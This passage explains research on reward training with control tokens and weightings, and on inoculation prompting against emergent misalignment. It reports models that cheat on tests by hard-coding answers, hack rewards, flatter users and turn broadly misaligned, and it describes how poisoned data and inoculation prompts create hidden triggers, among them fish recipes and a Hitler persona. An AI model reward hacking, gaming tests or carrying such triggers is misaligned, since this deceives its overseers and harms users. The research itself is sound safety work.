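In the experiments above, the chat model never had to switch between standards for the same question. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the full objective, in which both the scorer and the model in training see the mode. The paper defines three pairs of opposing preferences for a reply: written for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. Taking one preference from each pair gives eight modes.

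GPT-4 judged which replies fitted each preference, and a single reward model learned from these judgments. During reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter chat model received a request together with three preferences, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The reward model then scored the reply once for each preference, and the average served as the reward:

$$r_m(x,y) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} r(x, p_k, y)$$

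Human judges compared this reward-trained model with the starting model, which received the same preferences as plain instructions. Leaving out ties, the reward-trained model won 56 percent of the comparisons. The judges also compared it with a model trained to imitate the replies that GPT-4 preferred. The paper's main table lists a 57 percent win rate for the reward-trained model, but the counts in the appendix are 94 wins and 93 losses, which is nearly even. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reward-trained model won 51 percent of the time against the instructed model and 52 percent against the imitation model.

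These results are only weak evidence for a conditional reward. They may even overstate its benefit, because Jang and colleagues chose which version of the trained model to keep by its average reward on the 50 test prompts.

GPT-4 also judged which replies were better in general, ignoring the preferences. A model trained with one ordinary reward for overall quality did best, while the model with eight modes did about as well as the starting model. The spoon example would suggest this result, since none of the preferences rewarded correctness.

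In a later experiment, Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the friendly and unfriendly options and retrained the model with the resulting sixteen modes. They compared it only with their preferred method, which trains a separate model for each preference and averages the weights of the models that match a user's choices. The averaged models won 59 percent of GPT-4's comparisons.

The printed samples come from the averaged models. Asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, one of the four sarcastic versions replies, "Are you really asking this question?" and another offers to send a research paper about banana stems. The study does not report how often the single model with sixteen modes was recognisably sarcastic when it was supposed to be.

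### A scorer that ignores the mode

The conditional objective fails if the scorer's rewards don't depend on the condition. In the spoon example, suppose the scorer gives each reply the average of its helpful and sarcastic rewards in both modes. Both modes then move towards B with 72 percent, even though the token is in the model's input. Any remaining difference between the modes must come from the starting model.

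Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models for a similar weakness. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technicality. They then wrote four versions of the request, each making a different reply the best. For example, a question about armed robbery became a request for a precise legal definition in one version and for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop in another.

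Each reply is the right choice for one version of the request and the wrong choice for the other three, so a scorer that ignored the differences between versions would order exactly half of the pairs correctly and pick the best of the four replies 25 percent of the time. The best results were 70.0 percent on pairs and 49.3 percent on picking the best reply. Two chat models trained with DPO, used as scorers, ordered only about 55 percent of pairs correctly.

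Some of the mistakes may be debatable, because language models wrote the requests and did most of the checking. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand. Even so, a developer can't assume that an ordinary reward model's scores will reflect a style instruction in the prompt.

Other tests can fail to reveal this problem. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which one reply satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. Their scorer chose correctly 91.6 percent of the time when given the principle. An ordinary reward model scored 89.5 percent without it, a difference of about ten pairs. The principles included accuracy, relevance and lack of repetition, and a reply that fails one of these is usually worse by any standard.

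NVIDIA's slower scorer, which reasons about the principle before scoring, did worse on this test, at 83.8 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models, which learn mainly from mathematics and code, still judge correctness when the question is about something else.

A developer can check a scorer by giving it the same replies under both modes. In the spoon example, reply A should win under "helpful" and reply B under "sarcastic". If the same reply wins under both modes on most prompts where the winner should change, the reward doesn't depend enough on the mode.

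### Scores on different scales

Ordinary preference training uses only the differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that a score such as −14.5 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to that prompt. The scores for two modes can easily end up on different scales.

Adding a constant to every score in one mode doesn't change the best policy, because the constant cancels in the formula. Changing the spread of the scores does change the policy, even if their order stays the same. If the sarcasm scorer gave A, B and C scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.09 instead of 0, 1 and 0.9, with $\beta$ still at 0.2, the sarcastic mode would give the plain reply 24 percent of the time instead of 0.4 percent. If the scores were 0, 10 and 9, the KL penalty would barely restrain that mode, and the model would be more likely to exploit the scorer's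 mistakes.

The penalty in InternLM2's loss limits the range of the scores but doesn't make their spread equal across kinds of preference. Scores for one kind could span the whole range from −5 to 5 while scores for another spanned a tenth of it. A developer could divide each mode's scores by their spread before training, or choose a separate $\beta$ for each mode.

A single reward model may also help. Jang and colleagues found that one reward model given different preference prompts worked better than several separate ones. They suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to put on a common scale.

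### One compromise voice

Hiding the standard from the chat model does little harm if the standards rarely conflict. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with their reasoning scorer, which judged each reply by a principle that Qwen3-32B never saw. The model's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, where a score of 50 matches OpenAI's o3-mini. With an ordinary reward model, the score rose only to 47.5. The ordinary reward model did not reason before scoring, so the principles may not explain the whole difference.

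Clarity, accuracy and relevance usually don't conflict, so a model can satisfy all three with one voice. If the hidden principles were "helpful" and "sarcastic", the same setup would produce the compromise in the spoon example.

Showing the model the token removes this problem from the formula, but training can still lead towards the compromise. In the spoon example, the first update in each mode makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. These are A and B in helpful mode, and B and C in sarcastic mode. Because the modes share weights, part of each update carries over to the other mode, and B is the only reply that both updates make more likely. A model that hasn't yet learned to distinguish the tokens will therefore probably learn the compromise first.

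Fine-tuning on labelled examples before reinforcement learning should reduce this risk, because the two tokens then already lead to different replies. The developer also has to include the token in the starting model's input when computing the KL penalty, so that the penalty pulls each mode back towards its own voice rather than pulling both towards the same default.

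## Tokens that state a score or a weighting of goals

A control token can carry a number, which lets users request a degree that a mode's name can't specify, such as slight sarcasm. The number can be a score the reply should earn, or a weighting of how much each of several goals should count. Researchers have mostly used imitation to teach models to follow scores, and reinforcement learning or related methods to teach them to follow weightings.

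### Trade-offs between two goals

In the spoon example, A (plain and useful) had a reward of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for sarcasm, B (sarcastic and useful) had 0.6 and 1, and C (sarcastic and useless) had 0 and 0.9. B beats C on both goals, so nobody who cares only about these two goals should want C. A is more helpful than B but less sarcastic. A and B form the Pareto front, which is the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

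If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on sarcasm, A has the higher weighted reward when $w$ is above 0.71, and B when it is below. The table shows the best policy at several weightings, with the same KL penalty as before ($\beta = 0.2$) and equal starting probabilities.

| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 62% | 38% | 0.38 | 0.96 |
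| 0.3 | 4% | 75% | 21% | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 72% | 12% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the kind of curve researchers use to compare methods. A curve further out means better replies at every trade-off, and a longer curve with evenly spaced points gives the user more control. Equal steps in the weighting don't produce equal steps in behaviour. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 adds 0.11 to helpfulness and lowers sarcasm by only 0.02, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers sarcasm by 0.46.

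### Asking for a high score

Quark (2022) extended the idea of "good" and "bad" tokens to several levels. It sorted a model's own texts into bands by score, put a token for its band in front of each text, trained the model on the results, and then prompted it with the top band's token. SteerLM (2023) labelled replies with values for several attributes, so a user could set each one separately.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, used finer scores and tried to find the best trade-offs between them. Their method has three stages.

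In the first, reward models score every reply in the training data on each goal. The software rescales the scores for each goal to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then writes them after the prompt to one decimal place. The model then undergoes conditional training, with the scores as the label. Bad replies are useful because they teach the model what a low score means.

Few replies in the data score highly on two conflicting goals, so the second stage generates more of them. The software prompts the model for the maximum score on every goal except one, which gets a random target. It scores the new replies and discards any that fall in the bottom 70 percent on every goal. The model then trains on the rest, along with original examples that pass the same filter.

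The third stage turns a user's weighting into target scores. With $N$ goals, the target for goal $i$ is

$$f_i(w_i) = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge \frac{1}{N} \\ N w_i\left(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}\right) + r_i^{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the training data. Suppose the scores run from −2 to 2 and the user puts a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. The software then asks for 2 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness. A straight-line mapping would ask for only 0.8 and −0.8, and it produced a worse curve in tests.

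Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two tasks: acting as a chat assistant, with helpfulness weighed against harmlessness or humour, and summarising Reddit posts, with readers' preferences weighed against faithfulness to the post. They compared Rewards-in-Context with two other methods. One used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each weighting. The other, Rewarded Soups, trained one model per reward and averaged the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weighting. Rewards-in-Context had the best trade-off curve for all four pairs of goals. With two goals and five weightings, it took 153 GPU hours, including two rounds of the second stage, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for the separate models.

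The comparison on summaries may overstate the method's advantage. Both competing methods started from a fine-tuned model that had already become less faithful to the posts, and Yang and colleagues suspect that their method did better because it kept the original model's strengths.

Rewards-in-Context doesn't train the model on weightings, so a new weighting is a problem only if it leads to an unfamiliar combination of scores. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could request target scores that produce harmful behaviour, much as someone could use a "bad" token.

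### Rewarding the requested mix

With reinforcement learning, the weighting can determine the reward itself:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for goal $i$. This is the conditional reward objective with a continuous weighting instead of a mode. Setting the weight to 1 for one goal and 0 for the others recovers the separate modes.

The model still has to receive the weighting somehow. Writing it in the prompt is easiest, but Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, found that their models often responded to it only weakly. Their method, Conditional Language Policy (CLP), therefore puts the weighting into the model's parameters. It keeps one copy $\theta^{(i)}$ of some or all of the parameters for each reward and averages them before generating a reply:

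$$\theta_w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \theta^{(i)}$$

All the copies start out identical. Each update changes a copy in proportion to its weight, so the copy for factual accuracy learns mostly from replies for which accuracy counted most. Once the copies differ, changing the weighting changes the network directly. If the weighting is given in a prompt instead, the network has to learn to use the number.

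Rewarded Soups averages parameters in the same way, but only after training each model on its own reward. Wang and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose three replies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two goals. Without a KL penalty, a model trained only on the first goal always gives the first reply, and a model trained only on the second always gives the second. The third reply is best when the goals are weighted equally, but neither model has learned to give it. CLP also trains on mixed weightings, so it can learn that reply.

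The main experiments tested news summarisation with T5, an older family of Google models, mostly at 220 million parameters. One reward measured whether the article supported the summary and favoured short summaries. Two others, for overall quality and for word overlap with a reference summary, favoured longer ones. CLP's curves were mostly better than those of Rewarded Soups and more spread out than those of a model given the weighting in its prompt. CLP responded well to the weighting after 10,000 training steps, while the prompted model still responded less after 60,000.

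With 60 million parameters, the prompted model gave almost the same trade-off at every weighting, but with 770 million, it covered a much wider range of trade-offs. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model, compared summaries from the 770-million-parameter versions. CLP with separate copies of only the attention parameters had a win rate 16.5 percent higher than prompting and 9.5 percent higher than Rewarded Soups. Copying every parameter gave leads of 11.6 and 4.9 percent, and copying only the last layer did worse than Rewarded Soups.

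Rewarded Soups did best when a single goal had all the weight, because it then uses a model trained only on that goal. CLP's training covered the whole range of weightings, so its results between the extremes show that it can interpolate between nearby examples, but not how it would perform if a whole region of weightings were missing from training.

### Choosing a winner by the weighting

Averaging parameters takes a lot of resources when each user of a service has a different weighting. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weighting back in the prompt and changed the training method. Their method, MO-ODPO, samples a weighting in steps of 0.1 and adds it before the prompt, for example as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The model writes two replies, and the reward models score them without being given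 the weighting. The reply with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in the usual DPO loss.

In the spoon example, A would be the preferred reply at a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, scoring 0.80 to B's 0.68. At a weight of 0.5, B would be preferred, scoring 0.80 to A's 0.50. The same pair of replies therefore trains the model toward opposite preferences, and only the weighting in the prompt indicates which preference applies.

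Gupta and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on two tasks: chat, balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, and summarization, balancing quality against factual support. With similar compute, MO-ODPO gave a better trade-off curve than Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and a prompted model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaging the parameters of two models, each trained with online DPO on one goal, gave higher scores on single goals but worse compromises. When Gemini judged the outputs, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percent higher than the other methods'.

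Prompting looks better in these results than in the CLP experiments. The training method probably explains part of the difference, because the prompted model trained by reinforcement learning again responded less to the weighting. The base models may also explain some of it. Gupta and colleagues did not include CLP among their baselines, so it is still unclear which method is better.

The choice of training weightings also made a large difference. On the chat task, drawing mostly extreme weightings gave a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, drawing mostly balanced weightings gave a model whose behaviour barely changed with the weighting. A developer would have to tune the mix of training weightings for each pair of goals. The test weightings were the same multiples of 0.1 that the model could see in training, so the experiment doesn't test other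 weightings.

In one example, a user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks, while a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning suggested a fake résumé. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, both models refused.

### Treating the weighting as a target

A weighted sum can be a poor way to control the balance between goals, even when training works perfectly. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game in which a fisherman can spend each step fishing or gathering wood, with a 50 percent chance of success at either. If wood has any weight above 0.5, the best policy is to gather wood all the time, so a user who sets the weight to 0.6 doesn't get a 60–40 split.

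Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), adds a penalty when the average rewards stray from the weighting. With $J_i$ for the PPO objective for goal $i$ and $\bar{R}$ for the vector of average rewards after rescaling, training maximises

$$c_1 \sum_i w_i J_i - c_2 \max\left(0,\ \text{MSE}(\bar{R}, w) - 0.1\right)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the rewards and the weighting. The software recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training to find an update that improves both parts. It uses an approximation that takes little computation, which let He and colleagues train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

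This penalty also counts a reward above its target as an error. The rescaling gives an average reply a reward of 1 and adds 0.5 for each standard deviation above average, so a weight of 0.3 on humour sets a target 1.4 standard deviations below average. The penalty then pushes humour down even when the jokes don't make the answer less helpful. That makes sense for a user who wants few jokes, but less so for harmlessness, since most users would accept more of it than they asked for if the reply were no worse in other ways.

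He and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 11 weightings and compared it with Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and five separately trained models. The table shows the hyper-volume, the area between the curve and a fixed low point, and Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order of the results follows the weighting perfectly.

| Goals and measure | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | Separate models | Rewarded Soups |
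|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness, area | 14.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness, area | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Humour and helpfulness, tau | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness, tau | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

MOC's lead in area is large for humour and small for harmlessness. The paper says MOC significantly outperforms all the baselines on tau, but the separate models, which had only five weightings to put in order, tied with it.

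This study tested weightings that were missing from training, using four random sets for each pair of goals. MOC kept a tau of 1.00 on all eight sets, while Rewards-in-Context scored between 0.60 and 1.00. MOC also had the larger area on every set, by margins ranging from 2 percent on one humour set to 60 percent on one harmlessness set. Training included both extremes, so every new weighting lay between weightings used in training, and He and colleagues call this interpolation.

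The areas for unseen weightings are hard to compare with those in the table. The paper's explanation for the difference is that the new weightings don't cover the whole front, but that should make the areas smaller, and most of them grew. The area for Rewards-in-Context rose from 6.7 to more than 16 on humour but stayed between 9.3 and 10.4 on harmlessness.

In all these tests, the scores came from reward models like those used in training, with no human judges. Each of the four papers also ranks its own method first overall.

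### Is it safer to ask for a high rating?

Some people who work on AI safety have argued that, for current language models, training on rated text and then asking for a high rating is better than reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning steers the model towards whatever scores best, while a model that imitates rated text is trained to reproduce the full range of replies that people would rate highly. Imitation should therefore preserve variety, which helps a user who wants to choose among several suggestions.

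Another part of the argument is that imitation should exploit the raters' mistakes less, provided the user asks for a high score that people regularly reach. Suppose that of every 1,000 replies a starting model writes, 899 are dull and score 5, 100 are good and score 8, and one is a worthless trick that scores 10. The best policy under reinforcement learning gives the trick 35 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 97 percent with $\beta = 0.25$. A perfect imitator gives only good replies when asked for a score of 8, but only the trick when asked for 10.

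The benefit therefore depends on requesting the right score. Rewards-in-Context sets the requested score to the highest in the data for every goal with at least an average share of the weight, and replies that exploit flaws in the reward model would tend to have such scores. Its second stage also keeps replies that a reward model scored highly, so each round makes the method a little more like reinforcement learning, and replies that exploit the reward model can become training examples.

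Asking for more than the data contains is extrapolation. In the example, no reply scores 12, so the training data doesn't determine what a model asked for 12 should write. It might write an even better reply, or a worse trick. Yang and colleagues found that with a single reward, higher requests generally led to higher scores, and suggest this could continue beyond the data. They cap each target at the highest score in the data, but the combination of targets can still be new. With equal weights, the software asks for the maximum on every goal at once, which perhaps no reply in the data achieved.

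Imitation may also limit how good the model gets. When Gupta and colleagues trained for one to three epochs on summaries, Rewards-in-Context reached a wide curve early and then stopped improving, while MO-ODPO kept improving. People who favour asking for a rating concede that it makes learning harder, because the model has to learn bad replies as well as good ones, and that performance tends to be worse.

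Critics also dispute the claim about variety. They point to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated samples, which gave such repetitive answers that people mistakenly blamed reinforcement learning. One response is that training a model on its own highly rated outputs may amount to a step of reinforcement learning. Overfitting could also have caused the repetition, and OpenAI published few details. The model also wasn't trained to produce replies at different ratings, so it is a poor test of the proposal.

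The formulas don't settle the question. With a KL penalty, the best policy under reinforcement learning keeps replies with equal scores in their original proportions, so the 100 good replies in the example would stay as varied as before. Variety disappears when the scorer rates some of these replies slightly higher and the penalty is weak. The four studies provide little evidence on this. He and colleagues report "diversity", but they measure it as the distance between average rewards at different weightings, which doesn't show how much replies to one prompt differ.

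The concern about exploiting the scorer has more support. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed 10 percent of the word-overlap reward into the factual-support reward to reduce reward hacking. A weighting token can remove that kind of protection if a user puts all the weight on one goal, because the other goals' scorers then have no effect. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini as an outside judge partly because models are "liable to hack" the rewards they train on. MO-ODPO still beat Rewards-in-Context under that judge, so its lead probably didn't come only from exploiting the reward models.

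The evidence so far suggests that optimisation performs better than imitation. Imitation is still a reasonable choice when the scorer is unreliable and the data already contains enough good replies, as long as the developer does not ask for the top score.

### From harmlessness to sarcasm

The main experiments in these four papers cover helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and summary quality. Humour is the closest of these to sarcasm, and MOC's weighting worked well for it. That is encouraging, but a humour scorer can work just by recognising jokes, while sarcasm often depends on the previous turn.

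Harmlessness is a less useful guide to how a sarcasm setting would work. It conflicts with helpfulness mainly on risky requests, so a model can learn much of the trade-off by deciding when to refuse, whereas a sarcasm setting has to change nearly every answer. The brevity results are also indirect, because Wang and colleagues rewarded factual support and the summaries became shorter as a side effect. Rewarding sarcasm could have side effects too, such as rudeness.

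A weighted sum may also rule out mild sarcasm. Suppose a fourth reply about the spoon scores 0.78 for helpfulness and 0.5 for sarcasm. Neither A nor B beats it on both goals, so it belongs on the Pareto front. But at every weighting, either A or B has a higher weighted reward. As the user raises the weight on sarcasm, the best reply jumps from plain to fully sarcastic. With a target score, as in MOC or Rewards-in-Context, the user can at least request the level in between.

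The curves in all four papers plot average scores, which wouldn't reveal this jump. A model that is fully sarcastic in half its replies and plain in the rest can have the same average as one that is mildly sarcastic every time. A developer could check by generating many replies to the same question at a middle setting and looking at their individual scores. Two clusters would mean the number controls how often the model is sarcastic, and a single cluster in the middle would mean it controls how sarcastic each reply is.

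## When training behind a prompt creates an unwanted mode

Developers normally put a control token in front of training text so they can call up the behaviour later. Inoculation prompting uses a similar setup to keep a behaviour out of the finished model. It suits training data that teaches something useful but also has a flaw, such as rudeness. During fine-tuning, each flawed example includes an instruction asking for the flaw. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the instruction, hoping the model will keep what was useful without the flaw.

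### Asking for the flaw

Two teams published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the system prompt during training included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish without that prompt, but it still often wrote in capitals.

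They repeated this with Qwen2.5 7B, where removing the unwanted habit was easier than keeping the wanted one. After inoculation against capitals, the model wrote ordinary Spanish in 96 to 100 percent of replies, depending on the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, it wrote capitalised English in 75 percent of replies when the prompt asked it to be concise, but in only 35 percent when it didn't.

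Inoculation prompting probably works because an instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish words likely, so they add little to the loss. To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen that a character called Alice speaks German. The prompt "You are Alice" then inoculated the model against German, but it did not do so without that earlier training.

A more serious use is preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment.

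Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with three datasets: insecure code, solutions that cheat on their tests, and odd artistic tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training brought misaligned answers close to zero for all three. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, probably because it described malice in general rather than bad code.

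The prompt's exact wording matters. "You are malicious" worked almost perfectly, while "You are evil" was much less effective. In another experiment, training raised the share of replies naming the owl as the model's favourite animal from 10 to 25 percent. A prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked on the same idea separately in *Inoculation Prompting* and took the name from Tan. They tested it on smaller models with four kinds of flawed data.

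| Model | Flaw in the training data | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Programs that pass the visible test by hard-coding its answer | Less cheating and more correct programs |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have high ratings | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to this false pattern |
| Gemma 2B | The user's answer is always right, and the model always praises it | Most prompts that treated the user as right reduced agreement with wrong answers, with a small loss of accuracy |
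| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Four of five prompts reduced harassment, and persuasiveness rose slightly |

On the programming task, every training example contained a cheating solution, yet training with two of the four inoculation prompts produced models that solved more problems than before training. The models could still learn syntax and the answer format from the cheating programs. Inoculation generally worked better than the simpler approach of training as usual and adding a warning against the flaw at test time.

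Small changes in wording mattered here too. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the Gemma model's habit of agreeing with users, but it was much less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

### How much carries over

Wichers and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Let $T(M,C)$ be how strongly a model $M$ shows a trait in a context $C$. The starting model is $M_0$, and $M_s$ is the model after training with the instruction. $C_0$ is the ordinary context, and $C_s$ is the context with the instruction. The carry-over factor is

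$$k = \frac{T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0)}{T(M_s, C_s) - T(M_0, C_s)}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the change that training causes with the instruction present, and the top is the change without it. If $k$ is 1, everything the model learns behind the instruction carries over to ordinary use, and if $k$ is 0, nothing does. Suppose training brings the trait, with the instruction present, to its level in the data, $T^*$. Then

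$$T(M_s, C_0) = T(M_0, C_0) + k\left(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\right)$$

The term in brackets is what the model still has to learn after reading the instruction. The table shows an invented example, with levels from 0 to 100, in which the instruction is to cheat on programming problems.

| Trait | Before training | Before training, with instruction | In the data | Left to learn | After training, k = 1 | After training, k = 0.2 |
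|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, weak instruction | 5 | 20 | 90 | 70 | 75 | 19 |
| Cheating, strong instruction | 5 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Programming skill | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 48 |

With the strong instruction, the model already cheats as much as the training examples do, so training teaches it no further cheating and $k$ doesn't affect how much it cheats in ordinary use. The instruction doesn't improve its programming, so the model still learns that skill from training, and a high $k$ carries it over to ordinary use. With a weak instruction, a low $k$ would limit the cheating that carries over, but it would also keep out most of the programming skill.

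The model predicts that the best inoculation prompts are those that bring out the flaw most strongly before training. In four tests, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the flaw and how well it worked as an inoculation prompt ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. A developer can therefore compare candidate prompts without training a model with each one.

To estimate $k$, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that had two traits, using an instruction that asked for only one. They measured eight traits in each of four experiments, and $k$ was consistently close to 1, though it fell a little for large changes. With an instruction to be brief, the model still learned nearly all the playfulness but did not learn to be brief. An instruction to be playful also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful replies tend to sound empathetic already.

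One result doesn't fit the formula. Before training, none of the instructions made Qwen 2 7B cheat, probably because it hadn't learned to follow instructions. They should therefore have worked no better than irrelevant instructions, but they worked much better. Perhaps the model learned to follow them early in training, before it had learned to cheat in general.

A good switch between modes needs a $k$ near 0 for style, so that training the sarcastic mode doesn't make the helpful mode sarcastic. It needs a $k$ near 1 for competence and honesty, so that the helpful mode also benefits from facts the model learns in the sarcastic mode. Many of the eight traits were stylistic, such as playfulness and brevity, but their $k$ was still close to 1. A developer who trains only the sarcastic mode should therefore expect the helpful mode to change as well.

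Training on examples of the other mode helps keep the styles apart. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered new questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When they included an instruction to speak Spanish in only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French without the instruction. But examples of both modes aren't always enough, since reasoning can still leak into direct answers.

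### The trait comes back

Inoculation doesn't remove the trait from a model. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested them with different system prompts. "You are evil" easily brought back misaligned answers. More surprisingly, "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did too, though to a lesser degree.

Inoculation can also make a model more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt asks for it, as happened in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of those two, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied more often with unrelated harmful requests.

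Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless-sounding prompts could have the same effect. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same "malicious, evil" instruction. The copies gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because the bad behaviour depends on cues that resemble the training data or the inoculation prompt.

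In another experiment, the training data combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of replies when the test question asked for that format.

With "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the inoculation prompt, seven of ten trained models adopted such a character in at most 1 percent of replies when tested without the prompt. When the prompt was present at test time, the rate was nearly 100 percent, far higher than without inoculation. Prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many replies. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0 to 90 percent across models that differed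 only in their random training seed.

These averages exclude one of the ten models, where inoculation had failed. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, worked in every training run. With this prompt, the persona returned only under very similar prompts, so how readily other prompts bring it back depends heavily on the wording of the inoculation prompt.

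The owl experiment had already suggested that an instruction's opposite could work as a trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did. The "always" and "never" versions of an instruction may produce much the same internal state.

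A trigger can also form without a prompt in front of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of answers were misaligned. The topic of fish had accidentally become a control token for a mode that was harmful in more ways than the recipes were.

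A developer can test for this if they know about the poisoned recipes, but otherwise they are unlikely to think of asking about fishing trips.

### Whose answers the model learns from

Most of these experiments used answers that the model hadn't written, which may make the problem worse because some of that text is unlikely output for the model even with the inoculation prompt. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly, and varied the source of those answers. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

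| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B without thinking | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written after thinking, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written after thinking, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, only the exact inoculation prompt brought out misaligned answers. Harmless variants and opposites of that prompt had no effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

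Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helps because it gives a reason for the bad answer, such as that the user wants a wrong one. That can account for only part of the improvement, because most of the drop, from 18.4 to 6.3 percent, came with data that contained an empty thinking block and no reasoning.

These results matter for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own replies and often reasons before replying. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in its production reinforcement learning, and that it had begun using them to train its Claude models. The flaw in that case was reward hacking, or earning reward through tricks such as tampering with tests.

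Anthropic measured those reductions without the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models behave when a similar prompt appears in the input. Anthropic also tried rewriting finished transcripts to include a prompt that allowed hacking, then fine-tuning on them. This did not prevent misalignment, particularly in tests where the model worked as an agent. This result fits the pattern in the smaller experiments.

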